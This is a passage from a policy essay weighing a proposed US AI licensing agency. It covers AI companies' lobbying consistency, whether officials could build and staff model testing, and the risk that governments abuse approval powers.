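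A company's conduct is better evidence. A company that cares mainly about safety should support a rule that costs it more than its rivals, keep supporting the rule when lawmakers are ready to pass it, and take the same position in private and in court as it does in public. Altman's reversal in 2025 counts against him, though he may sincerely have feared losing the lead to China. In its plan, OpenAI also opposes giving developers blanket protection from liability, while its lawyers dispute its liability in the suits over ChatGPT. A company may defend itself in court and still want better law, and it could show that it does by backing a bill that made developers liable to outsiders.

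Some evidence points the other way. No law required OpenAI to pause training in September, and pausing presumably slowed it in its race with Anthropic. Anthropic's record is mixed too. Its October draft bill set a much higher bar for blocking a model than the failed test it had proposed in June. Lawmakers can act without settling these questions, because a company's selfish reasons for wanting a rule do not make the rule bad, provided officials check whom it would constrain.

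### Could officials keep up?

R Street argues that many official reviews would be obsolete before they were finished. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, found technical and institutional obstacles to licensing, registration, disclosure and audits. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. Even simpler terms can take years to define. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting serious cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents to report.

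However, the alternatives need the same measurements. Without them, an insurer cannot set a fair premium, a judge cannot tell whether a company was careless, and readers cannot interpret a safety report. A single agency also uses the available experts more efficiently than a dozen regulators competing for them. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

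Recruitment would still be hard. OpenAI suggests using the flexible hiring rules from the government's CHIPS programme of semiconductor subsidies, and bringing in experts from industry for short terms. SCSP warns that rotating experts bring conflicts of interest and that companies may hesitate to show them trade secrets, whereas permanent staff are more independent but cost more. The shortage of experts and tests is a good reason not to give an agency a general licensing power at first. Congress could start by funding the testers and giving them access to models, then add a power of approval once their tests reliably predicted danger. State laws should stay in force in the meantime.

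### Could a government abuse the power?

Cato fears that officials could use unfounded safety claims to block models from companies they dislike. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers concentrates power and makes society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences against attacks and accidents.

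These objections are serious, but AI companies would still face a gatekeeper without a new agency, as the delayed release of GPT-5.6 showed. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September Altman called the administration's voluntary review of his next model a "productive process". Cato itself complains that the Fable 5 shutdown followed no known procedure, and thinks light regulation could help innovation by replacing such improvised decisions.

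The danger of abuse is reason enough to reject any agency that could hold back a model without published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge. If Congress cannot agree on those limits, it would do better to settle for disclosure, liability and a well-funded team of testers. An agency with those limits would leave a hostile president less room for abuse than the export controls did in June, but only if the law also stopped officials from using export controls to bypass the limits.
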